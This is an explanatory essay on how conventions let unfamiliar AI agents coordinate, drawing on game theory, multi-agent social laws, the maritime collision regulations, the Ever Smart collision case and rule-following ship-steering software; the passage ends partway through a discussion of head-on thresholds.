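# Rules of the road for AI agents that meet strangers: lessons from ships and rival navies

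## Why agents that do not know each other need conventions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, messages or accounts. Many companies now build such agents, and their customers use them to buy goods, make bookings and change shared records. Agents from different companies can therefore act in the same place at the same time. Two agents have an encounter when the result of one's action depends on what the other does at about the same time. Often the other agent is a stranger, meaning that the first does not know its developer, its instructions or how it is likely to behave. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, warn that agents acting on their own may cause unanticipated effects simply by interacting.

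Ships have long faced a similar problem. Two ships that meet at sea may know nothing about each other's owners or crews, but they usually pass safely because both follow traffic rules. Under these rules, one ship gives way and the other at first holds its course and speed. Such rules work as a convention, which is a regular way of acting that each party prefers to follow as long as it expects the others to follow it.

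Suppose two AI agents from different developers send out delivery trucks, one for a grocer and one for a furniture shop. The shops share a loading dock that has room for one truck and no booking system. At nine o'clock both agents have a truck ready. If both send their trucks, the trucks block each other and both shops lose the morning, but if both wait, the dock goes unused. The agents have never met, and they have no common operator to decide which truck goes first.

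### The go-or-yield game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, represents such a case as a table of payoffs. In each cell, the first number is the payoff for the grocer's agent and the second is the payoff for the furniture shop's agent.

| | Furniture agent goes | Furniture agent yields |
|---|---|---|
| Grocer's agent goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| Grocer's agent yields | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

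The numbers are invented, but their order is typical of a right-of-way problem. Going first is best, waiting for the other is slightly worse, a standoff is worse than waiting, and a collision is by far the worst.

Two of the four cells are stable, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its action alone. (Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.) When the grocer's agent goes and the furniture agent yields, the grocer's agent would drop from 1 to −1 by yielding too, and the furniture agent would drop from 0 to −10 by going too. The same holds with the roles reversed. Strangers have trouble coordinating because the table gives no reason to prefer one of these outcomes over the other. Two agents that reason in the same way from the same position will choose the same action, so they will either both go or both yield, and both outcomes are bad for them.

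They could leave it to chance. Let q be the probability that the other agent goes. Then

- going pays 1 × (1 − q) − 10 × q, which is 1 − 11q;
- yielding pays −1 × (1 − q) + 0 × q, which is q − 1.

The two are equal when q is 1/6. If each agent goes with probability 1/6, neither can do better by changing its own probability, so this is a third, "mixed" equilibrium. It is a poor one, because both trucks go in 1 encounter in 36, both hold back in 25, and one unloads while the other waits in only the remaining 10. Each agent's average payoff is −5/6, which is worse than the 0 it would get by always standing aside for a partner that always went.

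A shared rule can assign the roles by a fact both agents can see. For instance, if the truck coming from the north goes first, one agent gets 1 and the other gets 0. If each comes from the north half the time, both average 1/2. No arrangement can give a higher total, because no cell of the table adds up to more than 1. The rule does not have to be wise or fair in any deeper sense. "South first" would work just as well, as long as both agents use it.

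The rule helps only if the agents can rely on each other to follow it. If the other agent yields with probability y, the expected payoff is y − 10(1 − y) for going and −y for yielding, so going is better only when y is above 5/6. An agent whose turn it is to yield needs much less assurance, because yielding is better when the chance that the other goes exceeds 1/6. The threshold for going also rises with the harm from a collision. If a collision has a payoff of −100 instead of −10, the agent with priority needs to be more than 98% sure that the other will yield.

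A convention as a whole needs a standard well above 5/6, because most of its benefit comes from the last few per cent of compliance. If each agent independently does the opposite of what the rule requires in 1 encounter in 20, the average payoff is slightly negative, at −0.07. If each does so in 1 encounter in 100, the average payoff is 0.38.

The agent with priority needs to be able to predict reliably how the other agent will act. It does not need to believe that the other agent is considerate, that its developer is honest, or that the two shops are on good terms. Similarly, a driver who crosses on a green light relies on the cross traffic to stay stopped, without judging the character of the people waiting. Predicting conduct is easier for strangers than judging motives, because conduct leaves a record of a kind that motives mostly don't. Motives matter only where they change the payoffs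 and therefore the conduct to expect.

### Lewis on convention, Aumann on shared signals

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) covers his definition and the disputes about it. For Lewis, a regularity of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention only if everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to. People must also have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and if all but one person conform, everyone must want that person to conform too. Another regularity must have been possible in its place, as driving on the left could replace driving on the right. All of this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

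The go-or-yield game fits this account, though a little loosely. The closest example in the literature is a dropped telephone call, where each person would rather the other called back and paid, but would still rather pay than not talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an impure coordination problem because the two people's interests partly conflict. At the dock, the agents disagree about who should go first, but once the north rule settles that, each wants the other to keep to its role, whether that is going or yielding.

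Critics have challenged nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, and some of their objections bear on software. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. An agent whose developer built in a rule might not know of an alternative either, and the rule would work no worse. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore object to the requirement of common knowledge, which is hard for strangers to meet. In the dock example, an agent needs only a high enough probability that the other agent will yield. Margaret Gilbert objects that Lewis leaves out the "ought" in conventions, and that a circle of friends may have a convention of sending thank-you notes even when few still send them. She may be right about the meaning of the word, but a right-of-way rule that few agents followed would give no agent a reason to proceed.

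The game theorist Robert Aumann developed the concept of correlated equilibrium, which can be used to analyse rules that depend on an outside fact. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) defines it as an arrangement in which a chance event determines a suggested action for each player, and no player can gain by ignoring the suggestion as long as the others follow theirs. A single coin toss that both agents at the dock can see would qualify, with the grocer's truck going on heads and the other truck going on tails. A traffic light works in the same way, and so does the side from which a truck happens to arrive.

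Players sometimes do better when each sees only its own signal. Aumann's example is the game of chicken, in which both players get 6 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. When the players randomize independently, each averages 4⅔ in the mixed equilibrium. Now suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, with equal probability, and shows each player only its own instruction. A player told to go knows that the other will give way, so it gets 7 by going and would get only 6 by giving way. A player told to give way knows that the other is equally likely to go or give way, so it averages 4 by obeying and would average 3½ by going. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5.

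A signal is worth following only if it is accurate enough. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* describes a defective traffic light, on which green means only that the cross traffic probably has red. Whether drivers should obey it depends on that probability. At the dock, with an otherwise obedient partner, the threshold would again be 5/6.

Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, review laboratory experiments in which a mediator recommends actions to the players. They report that a vast majority of subjects follow the recommendation, though it is hard to tell which of several reasons leads them to do so. The subjects were human, so the result does not carry over to software, but it is an example of conduct that can be predicted without knowing the motive.

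### Social laws and rules of encounter

Computer scientists met the same problem with robots. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), Shoham and Tennenholtz considered a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No one person could program them all, and nobody would want to reprogram every robot whenever one joined or left. But if every programmer worked without constraint, the robots would constantly have to appeal to a central controller or negotiate with each other. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a "social law", a restriction that each programmer obeys and can assume the others obey. Their first example, a rule that robots keep to the right of a marked path, prevents all head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation.

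To show what such laws can achieve, they worked out traffic rules for robots on an n-by-n grid. Under the simplest law, every robot moves constantly along one fixed route that snakes through the whole grid. No robots collide, even if they cannot sense each other, but a robot may have to tour the entire grid to reach the next square. A more flexible law assumes that robots can detect their immediate neighbours. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes first. With few robots on a large grid, a trip that would take n steps on an empty grid then takes at most about three times as long.

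That tie-break is another form of the north rule from the dock. Shoham and Tennenholtz also found that the familiar rule of giving way to whoever comes from the right quickly leads to deadlock when copied naively. If four robots reach a crossing from four sides, each has another on its right, so all of them wait.

A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer ways to reach its own goal, so a useful law has to allow enough predictability and enough freedom. Finding such a law automatically is hard in general (the problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly), but it becomes manageable when the agents have a simple enough structure. The scheme also depends on agents obeying the law. The paper ends with the question "How vulnerable is the society to rogue agents?" and does not answer it.

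*On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) considers agents with different designers, for whom some social laws will be irrational to obey. A law is stable if neither agent can improve its guaranteed worst-case result by breaking the law while the other obeys it. Tennenholtz treats a convention as a social law that fixes one particular joint action, while other laws only rule some actions out. Some encounters have a stable law but no stable convention, and some have neither.

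The convention in the go-or-yield game is stable if the other side follows it, but a developer might build an agent that always goes. Against partners that follow the north rule and take it for an ordinary agent, this stubborn agent collides in half its encounters and averages −4.5. If they recognise it, their best reply is always to yield, and it gets 1 each time. The stubborn agent would then benefit from being recognisable. Something outside the single encounter, such as a penalty or exclusion from the dock, has to deter stubbornness.

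Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein centred their research on designers' incentives from the start. Their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) gathers much of this research, according to Rosenschein's publication page at Hebrew University. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, still cite the phrase "rules of encounter" to describe what agent protocols, the shared message formats for AI agents, define. Zlotkin and Rosenschein separate the protocol, which is like the rules of chess, from the strategy, which is how a player chooses moves. Designers from rival companies agree on the protocol, and each then builds whatever strategy they like into their own agent.

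*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, a later paper by Zlotkin and Rosenschein, lists what such designers might want from a protocol. It should waste nothing, require little computation and communication, need no central decision-maker and treat all agents alike. It should also be stable, so that no company has an incentive to build a more manipulative agent. The north rule does well on these criteria. It assigns unequal roles, but it still treats all agents alike because any truck may be the one coming from the north.

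Their analysis also shows why a visible fact is a better basis for priority than a declaration. A car approaching an intersection can often tell from another car's lane where it is headed, but not how much it values getting there. In one of their examples, two agents must share a job with a heavy role that takes 6 units of work and a light role that takes 2. One agent would do up to 3 units to reach its goal, and the other up to 6. A bargaining rule that splits the gain equally gives the first agent an expected 2.5 units of work and the second 5.5. Because an agent that values its goal more is given more work, each has a reason to understate that value. A rule that gave priority to the more urgent truck would instead give each truck a reason to exaggerate its urgency.

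### Common interest, mixed interest and hostility

How much a convention can do depends on how closely the parties' interests agree. When their interests are the same, they rank the outcomes in the same way. For example, two agents may need to write dates in the same format but not care which one. Any convention will then work, neither agent has a reason to break it, and it can fail only if an agent does not know it or makes a mistake.

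In the go-or-yield game, both agents want to avoid a collision or a standoff, but they disagree about who should go first. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a compromise situation, meaning that each agent would rather be the only one there but prefers a deal to no deal. A convention can settle who goes first and largely enforce itself, because breaking it usually hurts the agent that does so.

In some mixed encounters, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Aumann shows that a shared signal cannot fix this. With his payoffs, if the players obeyed a coin toss that told one to cooperate and the other to defect, each would average 3, compared with 2 if both cooperated. But the player told to cooperate would get 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting, so the scheme fails. Cooperation can become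 a convention among parties who meet repeatedly and answer defection with defection. Strangers who meet only once cannot retaliate later, so they need outside enforcement to cooperate.

In a hostile encounter, one side gains from the other's loss. The pure case is the two-person zero-sum game, in which every gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. Forges and Ray note that correlated signals cannot make both players in such a game better off than a Nash equilibrium does. Predictability also becomes a weakness, because a pursuer knows where to wait for an agent that always keeps right. *Convention as correlated equilibrium* (1995) counts a correlated equilibrium as a convention only if every agent wants its intended action to be common knowledge. The agents at the dock meet this condition because each is safer when the other knows what it is about to do. The pursuer and its target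 do not, because both would rather hide their plans.

An agent cannot tell in advance what kind of stranger it is meeting. Some strangers might gain 2 from a collision, perhaps because their owner profits when a competitor's truck gets stuck, and they will go whatever the rule requires. If all other agents always keep the rule, an agent with priority still does better by going, but only while fewer than 1 in 6 of the strangers it meets are of this kind. Rivals are not necessarily of this kind. Competing companies, or the warships of rival navies, may oppose each other on almost everything, but a convention can still work between them if both would lose from a collision.

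## The collision regulations at sea

A collision harms both ships, whoever owns them, while a ship that gives way usually loses only a few minutes. Meetings at sea therefore have much the same structure as the go-or-yield game. Porathe (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, traces the need for written rules to the arrival of steam. Sailing ships had mostly moved with the same wind and tide, but steamships could come from any direction. In 1840 Trinity House in London, the body in charge of England's lighthouses, drew up two rules for steamers. A steamer passing another in a narrow channel had to keep the other ship on its own port (left) side, and steamers on crossing courses both had to turn to starboard (right). The Steam Navigation Act of 1846 combined these into one rule that gave both ships the same duty, whereas the modern crossing rule gives each ship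 a different one.

Governments agreed on the present rules, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, in London in October 1972. They took effect on 15 July 1977 and replaced a 1960 version. Under the *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs)* (1972), an amendment needs a two-thirds majority in two bodies of what is now the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. Unless more than a third of member countries object, the amendment takes effect on a fixed date for every member that has not objected. The common date is useful because a traffic rule works only if both ships follow the same version.

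### Noticing another ship and judging the risk

Rule 5 requires every ship to keep a proper look-out at all times, by sight, hearing and any other suitable means available. Rule 6 requires ships to travel at a safe speed, slow enough to take effective action to avoid a collision and to stop within a suitable distance. It gives no figure in knots, so the crew has to weigh visibility, traffic, the ship's stopping distance and other factors.

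Under Rule 7, the main test for risk of collision is the other ship's compass bearing, meaning the direction in which it appears. If the bearing stays about the same while the distance shrinks, the two ships will reach the same point at the same time unless one of them changes course or speed. A crew that is unsure whether there is a risk must assume there is. A changing bearing does not guarantee safety, since part of a very large ship, or the barge behind a tug, may still be in the way at close range.

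Under Rule 8, any action to avoid a collision should be positive and taken in ample time. If circumstances allow, a change of course or speed should be big enough for the other crew to notice easily by eye or on radar. Crews should avoid a string of small changes. Rule 16 requires a ship that must keep clear to take "early and substantial action". Porathe points out that the rules do not define "early" in miles or minutes, or "substantial" in degrees. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, suggests as a general guideline that ships pass two nautical miles apart in the open sea and one mile apart in restricted waters.

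### Which ship keeps clear

When two power-driven ships can see each other, their relative positions determine what each must do. At night, their lights show those positions.

| Encounter | What a ship sees at night | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | The stern light of the ship ahead | Keep clear |
| Head-on (Rule 14) | Both sidelights of the other ship, red and green | Turn to starboard, as the other ship must also do |
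| Crossing (Rule 15), other ship to starboard | A red sidelight | Keep clear and, if possible, avoid crossing ahead |
| Crossing (Rule 15), other ship to port | A green sidelight | Hold course and speed at first |

A ship carries a red light on its port side and a green one on its starboard side. Each shines from straight ahead to 22.5 degrees behind the ship's beam (the direction at right angles to its length), and the stern light covers the rest. The steering rules use the same angle to separate overtaking from crossing. In the UK Supreme Court judgment *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, Briggs and Hamblen (2021) point out that the rules on lights match the steering rules precisely.

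Rule 18 ranks ships mainly by how freely they can manoeuvre. A power-driven ship keeps out of the way of a sailing vessel, a vessel engaged in fishing, a vessel whose work restricts its movement, and a vessel "not under command", such as one with a failed rudder. Each of these shows its status with special lights at night and, unless it is under sail alone, with special shapes by day. Two black balls, one above the other, mean "not under command". The overtaking rule takes precedence, so a yacht under sail that overtakes a cargo ship must keep clear. The value of the cargo and the urgency of the voyage do not affect the ranking, so a captain gains nothing by exaggerating them.

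Ships in sight of each other also signal with their whistles. One short blast means "I am turning to starboard", two mean "I am turning to port", and three mean "my engines are running astern". At least five short, rapid blasts express doubt that the other ship is doing enough to avoid a collision.

The give-way and stand-on roles do not apply in fog, because ships that cannot see each other cannot tell which role each has. Under Rule 19, a ship that detects another by radar alone must take avoiding action in ample time if there is a risk of collision, and so must the other ship. Governments added this part of the rule in 1960, after a series of collisions between ships with radar. The best known was between the *Stockholm* and the *Andrea Doria* in 1956.

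### A crossing, minute by minute

In this example, cargo ship A is heading north and cargo ship B is heading west on a clear night, both at 12 knots (12 nautical miles an hour). If neither turns, they will collide at 21:20. A sees B's red light on its starboard bow, so A is the give-way vessel. B sees A's green light to port, so B is the stand-on vessel. The table gives B's compass bearing and distance from A, assuming every turn is instant.

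| Time | If A holds its course | If A turns 60° to starboard at 21:05 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | 045°, 5.7 miles | 045°, 5.7 miles |
| 21:02 | 045°, 5.1 miles | 045°, 5.1 miles |
| 21:05 | 045°, 4.2 miles | 045°, 4.2 miles |
| 21:08 | 045°, 3.4 miles | 035°, 3.3 miles |
| 21:10 | 045°, 2.8 miles | 024°, 2.7 miles |
| 21:13 | 045°, 2.0 miles | 000°, 2.2 miles |
| 21:15 | 045°, 1.4 miles | 340°, 2.1 miles |
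| 21:17 | 045°, 0.8 miles | 321°, 2.3 miles |
| 21:20 | Collision | 300°, 3.0 miles |

By 21:05 the repeated bearings of 045° have made the risk of collision clear. A turns 60 degrees to starboard to pass behind B. The officer on B sees A's red light replace its green one, and within three minutes the bearing has shifted by ten degrees. The ships are closest shortly before 21:15, when they are 2.1 miles apart, which meets the Nautical Institute's guideline. At 21:20 A can safely turn north again, having lost about seven and a half minutes of northward progress.

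A smaller turn would have been much less useful. If A had turned by only 10 degrees, the bearing would have shifted by little more than one degree by 21:08, and B would still have seen a green light. The officer on B could easily have concluded that A was doing nothing. The ships would have passed less than 0.4 miles apart.

B also has to hold its course. If B turned 60 degrees to port at 21:05 to try to pass behind A, the two turns would cancel out. The ships would collide at 21:16, four minutes earlier than if neither had turned.

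Now suppose A does nothing. Rule 17 takes B through three stages:

1. **B must hold its course and speed.** This duty begins once there is a risk of collision. Before that, both ships are free to manoeuvre.
2. **B may act alone.** This permission begins as soon as it becomes apparent that A is not taking appropriate action. At 21:10, with A still on the same course 2.8 miles away, B could sound five short blasts and turn. If circumstances allow, it must not turn to port for a ship on its own port side. By turning 90 degrees to starboard, it would join A in heading north at 12 knots, and the gap would stay at 2.8 miles. If A belatedly turned 60 degrees to starboard at the same moment, they would still pass 2.7 miles apart.
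3. **B must act.** This duty begins when the ships are so close that A can no longer prevent a collision by itself. Rule 17 sets no distance, because this depends on how quickly A can turn or stop. If that point came at 21:17, with 0.8 miles left, B would have to take whatever action would best help to avoid the collision.

A's own duty to keep clear lasts throughout.

The stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed, which in practice means remaining predictable. Briggs and Hamblen explain that it may still slow down to pick up a pilot or follow a bend in a river, provided its purpose is reasonably apparent to the other ship.

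The boundary between the second and third stages is less settled than the text of Rule 17 suggests. *A crash course in COLREGs*, a guide from the shipowners' insurer UK P&I Club, says that the stand-on vessel "must take evasive action" if the other fails to act. Rule 17 permits evasive action at that stage but does not require it, although a crew that waits too long may still be at fault under the general duty of good seamanship. The guide also describes a collision between two bulk carriers off Greece in which one crew mistook the encounter for a crossing, assumed their ship was the stand-on vessel and turned to port. A court found that ship mainly to blame.

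### When a ship may depart from the rules

The departure clause, Rule 2(b), allows for dangers and special circumstances that "may make a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". Rule 2(a) adds that the rules do not excuse a crew that neglects the ordinary precautions of good seamanship. Porathe finds the two hard to combine in practice, because a navigator must follow the rules but abandon them when that is the only way to avoid an accident, and the text does not specify how close the ships must be before the change. After a collision, one can usually argue that the crew broke one part of Rule 2 or the other.

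Courts have kept the necessity exception narrow. Briggs and Hamblen describe necessity as a stern test, citing a standard textbook for the requirement of clear proof that following the rules would have caused immediate danger. If captains could set the rules aside whenever another action seemed more sensible, each would have to guess what the other found sensible.

### *Ever Smart* and *Alexandra 1*

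The case that Briggs and Hamblen decided began on the night of 11 February 2015, outside the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates. The container ship *Ever Smart* was leaving through a dredged channel just under 0.2 nautical miles wide. *Alexandra 1*, a loaded oil tanker, was moving across the approach to the channel at one or two knots while it waited for *Ever Smart*'s pilot to transfer and guide it in. The ships were in sight of each other for 23 minutes, and their bearings barely changed during that time. *Alexandra 1* had *Ever Smart* on its starboard side.

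About 14 minutes before the collision, the master of the waiting tanker *Alexandra 1* overheard port control telling a tug to pass astern of it. The master thought the instruction was for *Ever Smart* and so did not make the usual turn to line up with the channel. Four minutes later *Ever Smart* strayed onto the port side of the channel, although Rule 9 requires ships to keep to the starboard side. Its pilot warned its master about a vessel to port and left the ship six minutes before the collision. After that nobody on *Ever Smart* kept a look-out, and the ship sped up. With 30 seconds left, port control and the pilot raised the alarm, but *Ever Smart* turned too late and hit the tanker at 12.4 knots. Losses were about $9.3 million for *Alexandra 1* and $2.5 million for *Ever Smart*.

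The legal dispute was about whether the crossing rules applied, which would have required *Alexandra 1* to keep clear. The High Court and the Court of Appeal held that they did not apply to a ship preparing to enter a narrow channel, because two sets of duties at once would cause confusion. They also held that *Alexandra 1* was not on a defined enough course to be "crossing", since its direction of travel had varied between 81 and 127 degrees. The High Court put 80% of the blame on *Ever Smart*, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

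The Supreme Court disagreed on both points of law. Rule 15 does not mention a steady course, and a crew can measure another ship's bearing much more easily than its course. Requiring a steady course would also leave some ships at risk of collision with no rule about which should give way. Briggs and Hamblen thought it "inherently safer" for two ships to know which must keep clear than for each to improvise without knowing what the other will do.

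The court separated ships approaching the channel into three kinds. The crossing rules apply to a ship that is merely passing the entrance. The narrow-channel rule applies instead to a ship that is on its final approach and already lining up with the starboard side of the channel. *Alexandra 1* was of a third kind, because it meant to enter but was still waiting, and the court held that the crossing rules applied to it too. A crew leaving the channel can see another ship line up for the entrance, but cannot see what that ship intends to do later. *Ever Smart* did not face contradictory duties, because holding its course included moving to the correct side of the channel.

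The case then went back to the original trial judge to divide the blame again. Teare (2022) found that *Alexandra 1*'s crew should have recognised the risk 18 minutes before the collision and made a substantial turn to starboard no later than about 13 minutes before it, when the ships were about three miles apart. Teare still put 70% of the blame on *Ever Smart*, the stand-on vessel, and 30% on *Alexandra 1*. The tanker *Alexandra 1* was barely moving and was waiting where port control probably expected it to wait. *Ever Smart* would have missed it by about 140 metres if it had stayed on the correct side of the channel, and Teare called its lack of a look-out gross.

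Experienced judges had read the same rules differently, and Teare said the Supreme Court's explanation of when to set the crossing rules aside was novel. Where two rules overlap, a crew may have only minutes to settle a question that took the courts years. But legal uncertainty does not seem to have caused this collision. In Teare's account, the main failures in the last quarter of an hour were a misunderstood radio call, a ship on the wrong side of the channel and a bridge with no look-out.

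### What accident records can show

Uğurlu and Cicek (2022), in *Analysis and assessment of ship collision accidents using Fault Tree*, used fault tree analysis to examine 513 collisions reported since the rules took effect in 1977. This method works backwards from an accident through the combinations of events that could have caused it. Of the 39 primary causes they considered, breaches of the collision regulations were the most important. A second statistical method pointed to errors of manoeuvring and perception. They linked 94.7% of the collisions to human error. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, quote a similar range of 89% to 96% from earlier research.

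Breaches are clearly common in collisions, but these figures do not show how much a breach raises the risk, because accident records leave out the encounters that ended safely. Suppose investigators find a breach in nine out of ten collisions. A breach would make a collision 81 times as likely if breaches occurred in one in ten of all encounters, but it would make no difference if they occurred in nine out of ten.

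Some harmless departures from the rules are probably routine. An officer on a fast ferry between Sweden and Denmark told Porathe, "We always keep out of the way of everything that moves." Strictly, a ferry that turns away when it is the stand-on vessel breaks Rule 17 if a risk of collision already exists and the other ship is complying. Sailors who know the ferry may find this convenient, but a crew new to the area would not expect it.

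Hindsight adds to the problem because the rules use words such as "early" and "safe". An investigator who knows that two ships collided can nearly always find that someone acted too late or went too fast. The human-error figures also cannot show whether software would have made fewer errors or merely different ones, because people were steering nearly all the ships in these records.

### When more than two ships meet

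The crossing rule covers "two power-driven vessels", and Rule 17 applies where "one of two vessels" must keep out of the way. The rules on overtaking and head-on meetings also deal with ships in pairs. The regulations have no procedure for assigning roles to three or more ships at once.

A third ship can therefore give a crew conflicting duties. In the worked example, ship B has to hold its course for A. If ship C then came from the north on a collision course, it would be on B's starboard side, and B would have to change course to keep clear of it. If four ships converged from four sides, each would have another to starboard, the same pattern that brought Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots to a standstill.

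Briggs and Hamblen ease the conflict by treating a manoeuvre needed to avoid a third ship as part of keeping one's course. That helps only if the crew of the first ship can see the third ship and work out what is happening. In other cases, crews rely on the general duty of good seamanship and, in immediate danger, on the departure clause. Porathe warns that in crowded waters such as the Straits of Malacca and Singapore, turning to avoid one ship may bring a vessel too close to another, leading to further turns with unpredictable results. Programmers must account for this when writing software for encounters among many vessels.

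### Why strangers can rely on the rules

Two crews can work out their roles from facts that both can see, without talking to each other. Briggs and Hamblen insist that this must be possible on every kind of vessel, even a small boat with only a hand-held compass. Electronic aids may be missing or in use for something else. At Jebel Ali, *Alexandra 1*'s automatic identification system, which broadcasts a ship's position and course, was not working, and *Ever Smart*'s radar plotter was tracking the pilot's launch instead of the tanker. If the facts are hidden, the roles may not apply. During the Second World War the *Alcoa Rambler*, an ammunition ship leaving Halifax in Canada, collided with a ship hidden behind anchored vessels. Its crew could not have recognised a crossing in time, so the Privy Council held that the crossing rules did not apply.

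Each ship's duty also makes the other's easier. The stand-on vessel holds its course so that the give-way vessel can plan a safe turn, and the give-way vessel turns sharply enough for the stand-on vessel to see that it has acted. A move does little good if the other crew cannot recognize it. In one English case, the *Contship Success* turned across another ship's path in 10-degree steps shortly before they collided. Its owners argued that it had become the stand-on vessel, but the judge held that the turns had not been clear enough to put it on a new crossing course.

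The rules also require less trust than the go-or-yield game. In that game the agents act at the same moment, so the one with priority has to be more than 5/6 sure beforehand that the other will yield. An encounter at sea may last 20 minutes, so ship B can hold its course at first, check at 21:10 whether A has turned, and still have time to turn away itself. B can therefore start by holding its course even if its crew knows nothing about A. This fallback depends on the crew keeping watch, which nobody on *Ever Smart* was doing.

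## Software that steers ships by the collision regulations

Like the officer on watch, a program that steers a ship must find the other ship, work out whether the two will pass too close, decide which rule applies and which ship keeps clear, choose a manoeuvre, and keep checking until the danger has passed. The collision regulations describe most of these steps in words that call for judgement, but a program needs numbers. Designers choose those numbers, so two programs can both follow the regulations and still differ on what each ship should do.

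### From a radar contact to a manoeuvre

Radar, cameras and the automatic identification system supply repeated estimates of another ship's position. A tracking program uses these to estimate the ship's course and speed, with some error in each. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, allow for the error by enlarging the other ship in the calculation and treating a wider range of velocities as dangerous, so their software steers more cautiously when its sensors are poor.

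The program then calculates the closest point of approach, which is where the two ships will be nearest each other if neither changes course or speed. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own ship, and w its velocity relative to one's own. Then

- time to closest approach = −(r · w) / (w · w)
- distance at closest approach = the length of r + w × (time to closest approach)

The dot means multiplying the two eastward parts, multiplying the two northward parts, and adding the results. A negative time means the ships are already moving apart.

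For example, suppose ship B in the earlier crossing makes 10 knots instead of 12. Ship A heads north at 12 knots, and B starts 4 miles east and 4 miles north of it, heading west. So r is (4, 4) and w is (−10, −12), which makes r · w equal to −88 and w · w equal to 244. The ships will be closest in 88/244 of an hour, or 21.6 minutes. B will then be 0.39 miles east and 0.33 miles south of A, a distance of 0.51 miles, and A will have crossed ahead of B. Small tracking errors matter, because if B is really making 10.5 knots, the distance is only 0.38 miles.

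Next, the program classifies the encounter, which determines the ship's role under the rules. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) uses a series of yes-or-no tests. Under these tests, a ship must give way in a crossing if a collision is possible within a set time, the other ship is in the sector to starboard, and the other ship is pointing across its path from right to left. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) sets the head-on sector at 10 degrees either side of the bow and the crossing sector from there to 112.5 degrees on the starboard side, where overtaking begins.

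Patil and colleagues' program plans a manoeuvre by choosing a velocity. For each ship that comes too close too soon, it marks out the velocities that would lead to a collision if that ship held its course and speed. The rules determine which side of this forbidden region the new velocity must lie on. The program then picks the permitted velocity closest to the one needed for the voyage. The calculation also treats shallow water as a set of circular obstacles. If no safe velocity remains, the program slows the ship to a stop, which takes time because ships respond slowly. The program repeats the process as new measurements arrive.

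### How "early" and "substantial" become numbers

Fuzzy logic is one way to handle vague words such as "early" and "substantial". It lets a statement be partly true, and a membership function gives the degree of truth from 0 to 1. For "early", a designer might give a score of 1 to a turn made 12 minutes or more before closest approach and 0 to one made 6 minutes or less before, with the score rising in a straight line in between. A turn made 9 minutes before would then score 0.5. If "substantial" rises from 0 at 10 degrees to 1 at 30 degrees, and the same turn is 25 degrees, it scores 0.75. The combined score for "early and substantial" is commonly the lower of the two, here 0.5. This avoids a sudden jump between a good turn and a bad one, but the designer still has to choose all four thresholds.

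Temporal logic is stricter. It is a formal language for conditions that must hold at particular times. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, use it to write the duties of the give-way vessel. With their numbers filled in, the crossing rule is roughly:

**G** ( a crossing begins and lasts 60 s → **F**[60, 135] turned at least 20° to starboard **and** **F**[60, 210] no longer on a collision course )

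**G** means "at all times", and **F**[60, 135] means "at some moment between 60 and 135 seconds from now". A crossing counts only if the ships could come within 1,800 metres of each other and are less than about 420 seconds apart at their present closing speed.

In the original worked example, where A and B both made 12 knots and would have collided at 21:20, this rule first applies at 21:13. A must have turned at least 20 degrees by about 21:15 and must be off the collision course by about 21:16:30. The last condition is the most demanding. If A waited until 21:15, a 20-degree turn would leave the ships passing only a quarter of a mile apart, and A would have to turn almost 90 degrees to get the full 1,800 metres. An officer who turned 60 degrees at 21:05 would satisfy the rule because it would never come into effect.

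The formula can also give a score, which Müller and colleagues call its robustness. A ship that has turned 15 degrees is 5 degrees short. Turning those 5 degrees would take 5.8 seconds at the fastest rate in their model, so the ship scores −5.8 on this part of the rule. A positive score means that the ship met the condition with a margin. The score makes it possible to search automatically for a ship's worst mistakes.

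### Where two programs can disagree

The regulations also don't specify how nearly opposite two courses must be to count as head-on (Jeong, Chadda and Quattrini Li, *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance*, 2024). Designers fill such gaps differently, and some of the resulting disagreements are more dangerous than others.

Differences in where programs set the boundary between head-on and crossing encounters are fairly harmless. Krasowski and colleagues write that designers usually set it at 5 or 10 degrees. If two ships meet on courses 8 degrees from exactly opposite, a program with the 10-degree setting treats the encounter as head-on, and both ships should turn to starboard. A program with the 5-degree setting treats it as a crossing, so only the ship with the other on its starboard side should turn. That ship turns to starboard under either setting, so the programs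 differ only in whether the other ship turns too.
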